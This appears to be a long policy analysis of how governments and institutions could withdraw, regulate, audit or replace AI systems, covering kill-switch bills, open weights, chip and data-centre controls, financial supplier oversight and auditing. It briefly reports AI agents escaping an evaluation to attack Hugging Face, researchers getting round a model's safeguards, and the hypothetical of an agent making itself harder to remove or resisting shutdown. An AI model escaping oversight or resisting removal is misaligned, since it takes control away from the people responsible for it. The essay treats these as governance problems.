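A separate Senate bill from the Republican John Kennedy would require a kill switch but let companies decide when to use it. Kennedy tried to speed the bill through on 16 September, but Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, as News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. Lieu's revenue threshold would exempt most such software, but software that ran on a large developer's model would still stop working if that model were switched off.

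### Incidents that begin in a test

Lieu and Moran say their bill responds to the Hugging Face attack and the use of export law against Anthropic's models, but it might not have applied to either.

The bill may not cover the Hugging Face attack, which began during an OpenAI evaluation, because it counts only what happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the exclusion arguably ended when the agents left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the agents were still working on a test that OpenAI had set them. They also ran partly on a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers companies based on the systems they offer to others. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, which may explain the poor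 fit. An amendment could fix it by counting any incident that affects people or computers outside the test.

The Anthropic case raises a different difficulty, because the bill may not cover it. The government acted in June after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. A weak safeguard is dangerous, but it doesn't clearly fit any of the bill's four categories, and the secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, nevertheless presents the bill as an answer to models with "insufficient guardrails".

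Europe has the same dispute about testing. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers conclude that it does not cover the summer's escapes, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports. A Commission official argued that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. That rule is sensible because an agent's attack does its victims the same damage whether or not the agent was being tested. But a court might find the rule hard to reconcile with the Act's text, particularly if the model was not yet on sale.

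### Disruption in an emergency

The Kill Switch Act mentions dependence twice. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the secretary must consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The secretary must also consider requiring developers to be able to move dependent work to a backup or an earlier version of the system.

Neither point appears in the provision on emergency orders. An order has to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". In the terms of the withdrawal model, the secretary must weigh *H*, the expected harm from leaving the system on, but need not weigh *c* × *T*, the loss from being without it. The secretary could still consider disruption, and could probably order a move to an earlier version, since the bill's list of possible actions is not exhaustive. But no provision in the bill would give the secretary information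 about which hospitals or power companies relied on the system, or how long they would need to replace it.

Notice would also be short. The developer would have to notify users as soon as practicable after receiving the order, so a hospital might learn of the shutdown at about the time it happened. An earlier version of the model would help if the fault were new and the hospital's software still worked with that version. If both versions had the fault, the hospital would need another supplier's system or its own staff. The bill places no requirements on hospitals, so they would not have to arrange either in advance.

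The bill is better suited to a system that resists being switched off than to one that people are afraid to switch off. Congress could improve it by making developers keep a confidential list of customers in critical services, and by making those customers test what they would do without the system. The secretary would then have some idea of *c* and *T* before an emergency.

### The price of refusing

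A company that disobeyed an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Reuters reported in August, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. If that unconfirmed figure is right, the company takes in about $178 million a day, about nine times the maximum penalty. Even if the order covered a model that brought in only a third of that revenue, the daily sales at stake would be about three times the maximum penalty.

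Revenue overstates what the company would gain by refusing, because running the model costs money. If the model's profit margin were below 11 percent, the penalty would wipe out the profit even if the model earned all of the company's revenue. The penalty is also much heavier for smaller companies. One that earned only the $500 million needed for coverage would take in about $1.4 million a day, and the maximum penalty would be almost 15 times that amount.

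Open defiance seems unlikely, since the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the order, and ignoring a court carries its own penalties. Delay is more plausible, because the bill excuses any violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. Read literally, this would excuse a company whose kill switch failed when the order arrived, as long as it repaired the switch within that period. The bill doesn't explicitly require regular shutdown drills, which would reveal such a defect earlier, but the secretary's rules could.

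### A last-resort power over data centres

A proposal in the British Parliament would give ministers a last-resort power to have data centres shut down in an AI emergency. This would extend the approach of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which, as introduced by the government in November 2025, already included rules for large data centres and let ministers give regulated companies directions on national security grounds. A shutdown power would appeal to a country that hosts foreign companies' systems, because the operator of a data centre in Slough has to obey British law even if the developer in California is slow to respond.

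The main objection to closing data centres is that AI workloads run in many places. A developer can serve British customers from Ireland or Virginia, and cloud software often moves work to another site automatically when one fails. Since Britain hosts only a small share of the world's AI computing capacity, closing every British site would leave most of a global system running. It would also hurt bystanders, such as banks and hospitals whose records may be held in the same data centres.

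The power would be most useful against a process that runs only on known machines in Britain, especially if operators could isolate the machines running it and leave the rest on. If the system were spread over several countries, British ministers would need other governments to act at the same time.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

All these powers depend on some company still being able to turn the model off. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can remove the original files, but it has no list of everyone who copied them and cannot delete the copies. An EU withdrawal order could stop a company from supplying the model further, but a recall would do little about the copies already made.

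In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta sent legal notices to websites that hosted the files, but copies continued to circulate. Users can also retrain a published model to remove its safeguards, so a model that was safe at release may be dangerous a month later.

The Kill Switch Act would do little about models that people can download and run themselves. A developer that only posts files for download may not count as offering a hosted service, and a small company that runs someone else's open model would probably fall below the revenue threshold. When updating the definitions, the secretary must consider how developers make weights available, but no definition can give a developer control over files on other people's computers. SB 1047 accordingly limited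 its shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled.

Law can still reach many of the people who use open weights. A government could forbid hospitals and banks from running a particular model, and most would obey. It could also order the big hosting sites to remove the model. Criminals and hostile states would keep their copies, so a recall would work best on the users least likely to cause deliberate harm.

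Open weights also limit how much time an authority gains by withdrawing a closed model. The best open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so a dangerous ability that an authority removes from the market in January could be freely available by summer. Those months may be enough to repair software flaws or prepare hospitals, but a recall alone would not keep the ability out of circulation. Law can therefore control an open model itself only until it is published. Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable when a developer can turn its model off, but it is much riskier when the model is open.

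### Could the duty rest on the AI system?

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue instead that developers should design AI agents to obey the law themselves. Such an agent would refuse to act illegally even if its user ordered it to. The paper contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and will break the law for them.

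Under the proposal, the law would place duties on AI agents without giving them rights or making them legal persons. Developers would train agents to consider what the law requires before acting, and governments could require evidence of this before allowing agents into sensitive work. O'Keefe and his co-authors are especially concerned about agents that exercise state power. A government that wants to do something illegal currently needs officials and soldiers to carry it out, and some may refuse. Replacing them with AI agents that follow illegal orders would remove that check.

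The idea is attractive where people depend on a system too heavily to withdraw it. An agent that reliably refused to commit crimes would reduce *H* without anyone having to switch it off, but it would not prevent harm that is legal. Amodei objected to AI surveillance partly because lawmakers had not foreseen it, and an agent that followed existing law might still carry it out.

One objection is that punishment cannot deter an AI agent because, as Veitch pointed out, no sanction can motivate it. O'Keefe and his co-authors avoid this difficulty by having developers train the agent to obey the law. But developers need a reason to spend money on that training, and customers may prefer an agent that will break the law for them. The law therefore still has to threaten companies with punishment, and dependence on their AI systems can weaken that threat too.

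Another difficulty is that an agent would have to interpret the law. Laws are often vague, they conflict between countries, and judges disagree about them, as the two courts in Anthropic's case did about the government's motives. An agent may have to decide in seconds whether a loan rule discriminates unlawfully. It could refuse only clearly illegal actions and refer doubtful ones to a person. That would settle many everyday cases but slow the work down, and someone would still have to choose whose reading of the law the agent followed. If the developer chose, the Pentagon might object, as it did to Anthropic's restrictions, and the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could let the Pentagon treat training an agent to refuse orders as manipulation. If the government chose, the agent might accept the government's excuse for an illegal order.

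Verification may be the hardest part. Suppose an auditor gives an agent 3,000 independent legal tests and it passes them all. The auditor can be 95 percent confident only that the agent breaks the law in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 cases, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. At that limit, an agent that took 10 million actions a day would break the law about 10,000 times a day. Even this limit holds only if the tests resemble the agent's real work and the agent behaves the same way outside them.

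## Can regulation work on a system's surroundings instead?

Regulating a system's surroundings is appealing when the system's core is opaque, easily copied or constantly changing. For example, an AI agent that breaks the law once in every 1,000 tasks can do little financial damage if its account holds £100 and a person has to approve any larger payment. The limit works even if nobody understands why the agent misbehaves. The bank enforces it, so it still holds after the model is updated, and it applies equally to a downloaded copy.

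Some rules on a system's surroundings restrict what it can obtain or do, for instance by limiting its access to chips or money. Others reduce institutions' dependence on the system by requiring exit plans and tested fallbacks. Financial regulators have the most experience with this second kind.

### Chips and cloud computing

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue for governing AI through its hardware, which governments could use to find out who is building advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce rules. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide because they fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. Officials can count the chips and estimate how much computing they provide. A supplier can also refuse to sell a chip, whereas anyone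 can copy a model file. Very few companies can make the chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

American export controls are the best-known laws of this kind. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip there case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Chinese buyers have got round the controls by using smugglers or renting chips in data centres abroad. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access.

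Blocking chip sales does little about a system already in use, because the chips already in data centres keep working. A cloud provider can close a customer's account within minutes, but it has to know what the customer is doing. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers train large models. It had not finalised the rule when the administration changed a year later. Even under such a rule, a customer could divide the work between several providers or rent through a shell company.

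Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. A single server with eight chips can run many open-weight models, so a rule triggered by thousands of chips in one place would not cover it. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that controls on hardware could threaten privacy and concentrate power in the hands of whoever operates them.

### Data centres and power

Cutting off electricity is a cruder way to stop a data centre. Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, covers sites that draw at least 75 megawatts, including large AI data centres. If such a site connects to the grid after 2025, its utility must be able to disconnect it remotely in a grid emergency. The law is meant to keep homes supplied when power runs short, but utilities could use the same equipment to stop a data centre for other reasons if the legislature allowed it.

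Texas also paused grid approvals in August 2026. Such a pause can slow the growth of dependence on AI by delaying new data centres, but it leaves existing ones running.

Developers can avoid the grid by generating their own power, as xAI did in Memphis in 2024 when it ran a data centre partly on gas turbines. They can also build in another state or country. Cutting the power to a building stops every customer's work inside it, which is also a drawback of the British proposal to shut down data centres. Control over grid power is more useful for limiting growth than for removing one dangerous system.

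### Credentials, payments and agent identity

Revoking one agent's access is much more precise. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose shared technical systems, outside the agents, that govern how agents deal with people, companies and one another. They compare these systems to HTTPS, the protocol that lets people shop online without having to trust the network that carries their card details.

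An identifier could link an AI agent to a company that answers for its actions and show which tasks an independent body has certified the agent to do. A bank could then refuse agents without one. If agents used separate channels, the bank could cut off their traffic without interrupting its human customers, and a rollback system could reverse some of the agents' payments. If one agent became dangerous, the bank could revoke its credentials and keep using the same model elsewhere, which would be much less disruptive than losing the whole model.

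Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in October that it would work with industry and AI developers on a framework of this kind for finance, which is still only a plan. The framework would cover agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability. The FCA also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

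The easiest way around an identity system is for a user to give an agent their password, so that the agent looks like a person to the bank. EU law requires two proofs of identity for many electronic payments, which would stop an agent that had only the password. But the user may approve each request without reading it. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, describe a similar danger in infrastructure, where constant alerts can overwhelm operators and cause them to respond late or misread something important.

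*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a full licence issued as a digitally signed certificate. A hospital's software could check the certificate before running an AI system, and a regulator could revoke it. Each certificate would cover one use in one jurisdiction, so a system could lose permission to plan surgery but keep permission to schedule appointments. To qualify, a system would have to reach a threshold on each of five scores: risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control, and auditability.

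Nobody appears to have tested the scheme, and its formula is wrong as written. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, but a system passes only if the score is at or above the threshold. A more dangerous system would therefore pass more easily unless the designers inverted the scale. None of the five scores measures what the hospital would lose if a regulator revoked the certificate, so the scheme would make withdrawal quicker but no less disruptive.

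### Buying and operating AI systems

Customers can reduce that loss before they sign a contract. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to guard against lock-in when buying AI by including terms on moving data and models to another supplier, transferring knowledge and making prices transparent. The instructions exempted national security systems, including the classified networks from which the Pentagon later took months to remove Claude. Agencies usually avoid procurement rules through exemptions like this one.

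The EU's Data Act applies to private customers too. Since September 2025, a customer of a cloud service has been able to leave with no more than two months' notice. The provider must normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if a faster move is technically unfeasible. From January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. Researchers could use the Act to test the formal lock-in model's prediction that customers monitor a supplier more closely when they can leave it easily. However, the Act mainly helps customers move their data and software. A bank changing AI models also has to rewrite its instructions to the model, repeat its safety checks and retrain its staff, and the Act does little to reduce that work.

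From December 2027, operators of critical infrastructure will have further duties under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules cover AI used as a safety component in road traffic, digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. An operator must assign competent people to oversee the system, and must suspend it if there is reason to think it dangerous.

Suspending an AI system is practical only if its work can continue. Sharma and Pursiainen describe four degrees of human control, and the right fallback depends on the degree. People can take over tasks in which they already approve each important step, such as long-term planning or restoring service after a failure. They can also take over maintenance that an AI system runs under their supervision, if they have kept the skill. But some systems balance the load on an electricity grid within milliseconds,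 too fast for any person. The fallback there has to be another automatic device, and international standards already discuss surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that do not use AI.

An operator might avoid the high-risk rules by keeping AI in an advisory role. For example, an engineer may come to rely heavily on a general AI system for advice on repairing a substation, although the system is probably not a "safety component". American policy has the opposite problem of defining critical infrastructure too broadly. The Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, written in early 2024, points out that the official list has 16 sectors and includes casinos, ride-sharing and makers of vehicle paint. Rules for all of them would cover much of the economy and give officials no priorities. Mercatus favours a short list of systems that the country cannot do without.

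### How finance treats suppliers that it cannot easily replace

Financial regulators already compile short lists of this kind. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, combines duties on banks, insurers and other financial firms with supervision of their most important technology suppliers. It works in six steps:

1. Each firm keeps a register of its technology contracts and records which of them support a critical or important function.
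2. Its contracts must cover matters such as termination, the return of data, continuity of service, and inspection. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* describes these terms and the stricter ones for critical functions.
3. For each critical function, the firm writes an exit plan that identifies alternatives and explains how it would move to them. It has to test the plan and review it periodically.
4. The firm tests its own systems. The most important firms also hire specialists to attack their live systems at least every three years, and their suppliers may have to take part.
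5. Three European authorities, for banking, insurance and securities, combine the registers and look for suppliers whose failure would affect the whole sector. They consider how many critical functions a supplier supports and how easily firms could replace it. The supplier can respond before they decide, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains.
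6. One of the three authorities becomes the lead overseer of each designated supplier. It can request information, carry out inspections and recommend changes.

The recommendations are not binding. The overseer can fine a supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection. The fine can be up to 1 percent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for at most six months. For a developer with an annual turnover of $65 billion, the maximum would be about $1.8 million a day, or $325 million in total.

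If a supplier leaves a serious risk uncorrected, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend its service or end their contracts. The authorities must consider whether this would interrupt the firms' business and give them enough time to carry out their exit plans. DORA therefore addresses the main weakness of the withdrawal model, in which the authority discovers how much disruption withdrawal would cause only when it wants to act.

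How much DORA reduces disruption will depend on the quality of the tests. Managers would find missing contacts and contract terms in an afternoon's discussion, but they would have to move real work to another supplier to learn how long the change takes and how many errors the new system makes.

Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties" under a 2023 Act. The Treasury designates these suppliers, usually on the regulators' advice. A supplier qualifies only if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can then make rules for the supplier and investigate it (HM Treasury, 2024). The regime has six fundamental rules, similar to the high-level principles that banks follow,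 according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. A designated supplier must also prepare for how it would end its services in an orderly way and transfer the work to someone else.

British financial firms have a separate duty to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the longest or most severe disruption they could accept. Since March 2025 they have had to stay within these limits in severe but plausible scenarios. If a bank decides that customers can manage without payments for a day, a fallback that takes a week to start would not meet the limit. The withdrawal model requires nearly the same information, and regulators could ask for the same figure for the loss of an AI system.

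### Whether any AI developer is on the lists

No dedicated AI developer was on either list in early December 2026. The European authorities named 19 companies in November 2025. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) contains cloud providers, data centre owners, telephone companies, consultancies and data suppliers, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, which develops AI models, is listed through a subsidiary that sells cloud services.

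Britain designated its first four suppliers on 13 July 2026. The government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) lists subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. Five more followed in November: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. These five include suppliers of investment software and payment technology.

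That is less than Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted. In January 2026 it called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). After the first four designations, the committee was more cautious, saying that specific AI firms might also need to be designated as the use of AI expanded (Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026)).

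European officials expect to designate an AI developer eventually. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank said at a conference in Paris on 2 December that everyone expected to see one on the list "sooner rather than later". Marc Andries, who helps direct the oversight, said AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria, but he gave no timetable (CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*). A developer might welcome supervision because it would reassure cautious banks. British rules therefore forbid designated suppliers from presenting their status as an official endorsement.

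UK financial firms already show evidence of dependence on AI. AI from outside suppliers was present in 53 percent of the systems that firms considered most important, according to a Bank of England and FCA survey published in October (Wraight 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Legal 500 adds that 80 percent of the firms that answered the full survey had deployed AI agents, mostly to support human decisions. Only 105 firms gave full answers, and they may not represent the sector. The figures also don't show how much work would stop if the AI disappeared.

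Supplier concentration also matters. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that the three largest suppliers accounted for 44 percent of the model providers firms named and 73 percent of the cloud providers. Cloud was therefore a reasonable place to start regulating, though the 2024 figure for models is now old. The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* says it has since asked a group of outside experts to study the risk of many firms relying on the same model suppliers.

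Official registers may understate the importance of developers, because banks often use a model through another company's software. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) notes that banks have to consider these indirect dependencies too. Supervising a cloud provider can show whether its servers are reliable and whether another data centre could take over, but not what would happen if a government withdrew a model that the provider only hosts.

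DORA already affects AI developers through their customers. On 31 July the three European authorities set out how they expect financial firms to manage the risks of the most advanced models. Their statement placed no new legal duties on developers, but a bank may now ask a developer for more evidence about security, subcontractors and continuity. Such requests work only if the customer has some bargaining power. A small insurer is unlikely to get OpenAI to agree to the inspection terms it wants, but an overseer acting for the whole sector might.

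Even an overseer may have trouble reaching the people who make a supplier's decisions. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control the EU would have over American cloud providers, although the list includes some of their European subsidiaries. Under DORA, financial firms can keep using a designated foreign supplier only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of its designation. Officials can inspect and fine the subsidiary, but engineers in California may still decide how the model works.

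Interruptions are common enough for firms to learn from them. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29 percent began with a failure at an outside supplier (Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*). Two-thirds of all incidents caused little or no disruption. In November 2026 a Microsoft outage lasted 24 hours. Firms can learn from these events whether they can survive a short interruption, but seldom whether they could replace the supplier permanently.

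### What happened when banks had exit plans of their own

Banks themselves provide a longer test of planning for failure. After governments rescued large banks in 2008, the leading economies agreed to prepare for the next failure. They wanted to be able to close or restructure a bank without stopping payments or using public money, a process called resolution.

To plan for a bank's failure, the resolution authority first identifies the functions that must continue, such as payments and access to deposits. It then chooses a strategy, such as breaking the bank up or rebuilding its capital. The largest international banks have to issue enough shares and special bonds to cover heavy losses. Since 2022 the minimum has been 18 percent of their risk-adjusted assets. If such a bank fails, the authority can cancel the shares and turn the bonds into new capital over a weekend, and the bank reopens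 on Monday with new owners. The bank must also make sure its computer systems, contracts and staff would remain available throughout.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between governments, evaluated these reforms in 2021. It found that large banks had become more resilient and easier to resolve, and that the benefits to society exceeded the costs. Large banks still borrowed a little more cheaply because lenders expected governments to save them, but this advantage had shrunk since the crisis. The Board also found that obstacles to resolution remained and that governments had continued to support some failing banks.

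Credit Suisse's crisis in March 2023 tested the plans. Customers were withdrawing money after years of scandals and losses, and several American banks had just failed. The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready that would have wiped out the shareholders and converted bonds into capital. Instead, they arranged for the country's largest bank, UBS, to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. The state guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's possible losses, and the central bank offered very large emergency loans. The authorities also cancelled about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds.

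The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, argued that carrying out the plan would have caused an international financial crisis. Resolution would have given Credit Suisse more capital, but the bank already met its capital requirements. It lacked its customers' confidence, and nobody knew whether a weekend restructuring would restore that. It was also unclear how American securities law would treat the conversion of the bonds. The Financial Stability Board later concluded that resolution had been a workable alternative. The authorities chose a merger because it looked less dangerous at the time.

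The case has two possible readings. Resolution planning failed, because the authorities did not use the plan when a very large bank was in trouble. Or it partly succeeded, because a credible alternative strengthened the government's position in negotiations, and shareholders and some bondholders lost far more than they would have in a full rescue. I find — 

on balance — partial success the more persuasive reading, since the owners of a bank that expects to lose everything in a failure have more reason to be careful. But the merger left Switzerland depending on one much larger bank.

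Something similar could happen with AI. If a developer collapsed, a government might ask its strongest rival to take over the customers, which would keep hospitals and banks running but leave them with one fewer supplier. Resolution also solves only some of the problems that could lead to a withdrawal. Keeping a service going under new owners would help if a developer went bankrupt or defied the law. If the model itself were dangerous, it would remain dangerous under new owners, and customers would need a different system.

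### Adapting society and regulating companies

Exit plans are part of a wider strategy that Jamie Bernardi and colleagues describe in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argue that controlling what models can do becomes harder as training gets cheaper and more developers can build equally capable models, so society should also reduce the harm that a given capability causes once it is widespread.

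Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. Against an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, criminal penalties might deter the attacker, repaired software might block the attack, and emergency generators might limit the damage if it succeeded. None of these measures requires access to the model, so they also work when its weights are public. Adaptation works less well against harms that happen too fast or are too large to absorb, and Bernardi and colleagues present it as an addition to controls on models.

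In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose another way to avoid writing rules for each model. They argue that the law should regulate the largest developers as companies, much as financial regulation covers a bank and not only its individual loans. Spending on AI research could determine which companies the law covers. Such a rule would still apply if a company replaced its model or changed its training method. It could also cover models that a company tests or uses internally, such as the unreleased one involved in the Hugging Face attack.

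Rules that apply only to companies above a spending threshold could miss a small company that builds or modifies a dangerous model. A large company might also avoid them by moving risky work to a partner. Regulating companies therefore works better against dangers from the biggest developers, including widespread dependence on their products, than against the misuse of open models.

### Why a fallback may not work

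People lose skills that they stop using. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, compares colonoscopies at four Polish medical centres before and after they introduced an AI tool. Beforehand, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4 percent of the examinations they performed without the tool. The study did not randomly assign doctors, so a change in patients or workload between the two periods may explain part of the fall. But if experienced doctors can lose skill within months, a hospital cannot assume that its staff will be able to take over from an AI system unless they keep practising.

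A single firm may also be unwilling to pay for a fallback. Suppose a bank would lose £2 million a day without its AI system and would need 100 days to replace it. A tested fallback that cut the outage to 10 days would save £180 million if the system were withdrawn. If the chance of withdrawal is 2 percent a year, the expected saving is £3.6 million a year, so the bank would expect to lose money on a fallback costing £5 million a year. The fallback may still benefit society enough to justify its cost, because other firms suffer when a bank stops working, and because an authority can threaten withdrawal more credibly when customers are ready for it. The main argument for making fallbacks compulsory is that neither benefit appears in the bank's accounts.

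A cheaper approach is to design the software around a model so that the model can be replaced. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* reports that financial firms using AI for cyber defence said its value depended more on the surrounding tools, data and controls than on the model. A layer of software between these tools and the model can make the model easier to replace. But Maven shows how much rebuilding a change can take once software has been built around one model.

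The replacement may also make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. A second supplier protects a bank well if the first goes bankrupt or its cloud service fails, but much less if both suppliers' models share a fault because they were trained in similar ways. An older program or a trained employee may be a better fallback, even if they usually perform worse.

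Institutions may eventually put AI in charge of a system's surroundings as well. Banks already use it to look for weaknesses in their defences, and the FCA is investing in AI to fight financial crime. If the same developer's model ran a bank's payments and watched for intruders, withdrawing it would stop both the payments and the monitoring. An agent that managed credentials or decided when to switch to the fallback could also make itself harder to remove. This danger is still hypothetical, but a bank can guard against it by keeping payment limits, the power to revoke credentials and the switch to the fallback in ordinary software that its own staff control. The bank would then respond more slowly, and people and simpler programs will miss attacks that an AI system would have caught.

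## Can auditors see enough for the rules to be enforced?

A bank's payment limit works only if someone has switched it on, and a developer's promise to test its models is of little use if staff skip the tests before a busy launch. Regulators rarely have enough people to check this themselves, so several new laws and company commitments rely on outside auditors.

### How an audit works

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that staff will test every new model for hacking ability before anyone uses it inside the company, and that a senior manager will approve the results. An audit of that promise has five steps:

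1. Standard: the auditor establishes what the developer has to meet, in this case its own framework. A promise of "appropriate testing" would give the auditor little to check.
2. Access: the two sides settle which models, records and staff the auditor can reach.
3. Tests: the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests, compares the dates of the results with the date when staff began using the model, and asks who approved it.
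4. Report: the auditor describes what it checked, what it found and what it could not see.
5. Action: a regulator fines the developer, a customer stops buying, or the developer corrects the fault.

The auditor's access determines which claims the report can support.

| Access | A claim it can support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, through the interface that customers use | The model refused 98 percent of these dangerous requests | What the model could do without its filters, and how it behaves in rarer situations |
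| Several versions, including some without safeguards | The filters stop most of the dangerous answers that the model would otherwise give | Whether further training would bring out hidden abilities |
| Internals, meaning the weights and the activity inside the model | Retraining the model in these ways did not bring out the ability | Whether the company followed its own procedures |
| Records, such as test results and logs | The company tested the model nine days before using it | Events that nobody recorded |
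| Staff | The manager who approved the model had read the results | Facts that staff have forgotten or are afraid to mention |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, which depend partly on how much an auditor sees and for how long. At the lowest level, the auditor spends a few weeks on one system, with access to several versions of the model and a little non-public information. At the second, the auditor spends at least months and also gets internal documents, interviews and tests with the safeguards removed. At the third, the auditor stays for years and can inspect the model's internals and any area of concern.

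Even auditors with full access can still miss serious breaches of the rules, because there are too many records to read. Suppose one in every 10,000 of a developer's agent sessions contains a serious breach. An auditor who reads 5,000 sessions chosen at random has only a 39 percent chance of finding at least one. To have a 95 percent chance, the auditor would need to read about 30,000 sessions, which would take six people 50 working days if each read 100 a day.

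### What the new rules require

Illinois has gone further than any other American state. Its AI safety law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The law defines large developers by the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

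Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must receive everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer may forbid the auditor from copying material or taking notes. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls.

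The standard auditors apply is weaker than the access they get. They check a developer against a safety framework that the developer itself wrote, so one that promises little can pass easily. The audit covers only the Act's section on frameworks and transparency. The deadlines for reporting incidents are in another section, so an auditor need not check whether the developer met them.

The last step may be weaker still. The developer removes trade secrets and other sensitive details from the report before sending the state a copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. The attorney general, who alone can enforce the Act, may have to rely on a report the developer has edited when deciding whether to sue. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If Anthropic's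 reported annualised revenue of $65 billion is right, the larger penalty equals about 24 minutes of its revenue.

California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires anyone to hire one. SB 813 tells a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The agency will be able to suspend or remove organisations that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest. Its companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 (official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). From then on, auditors must register before selling the audits the law covers, and the public can report misconduct by registered auditors. SB 813 takes effect in January 2027, but neither scheme has begun to operate.

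California's lawmakers have repeatedly considered requiring audits. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of the state's frontier safety law would have required annual audits, with the results sent to the attorney general. The committee's analysis also describes a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would require audits twice a year by organisations that a federal centre licenses. The centre would receive the results and could refer cases to the US attorney general.

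Company commitments have moved faster than the laws. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October, six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Without customer data, METR may struggle to check how people misuse Claude or how heavily a hospital depends on it.

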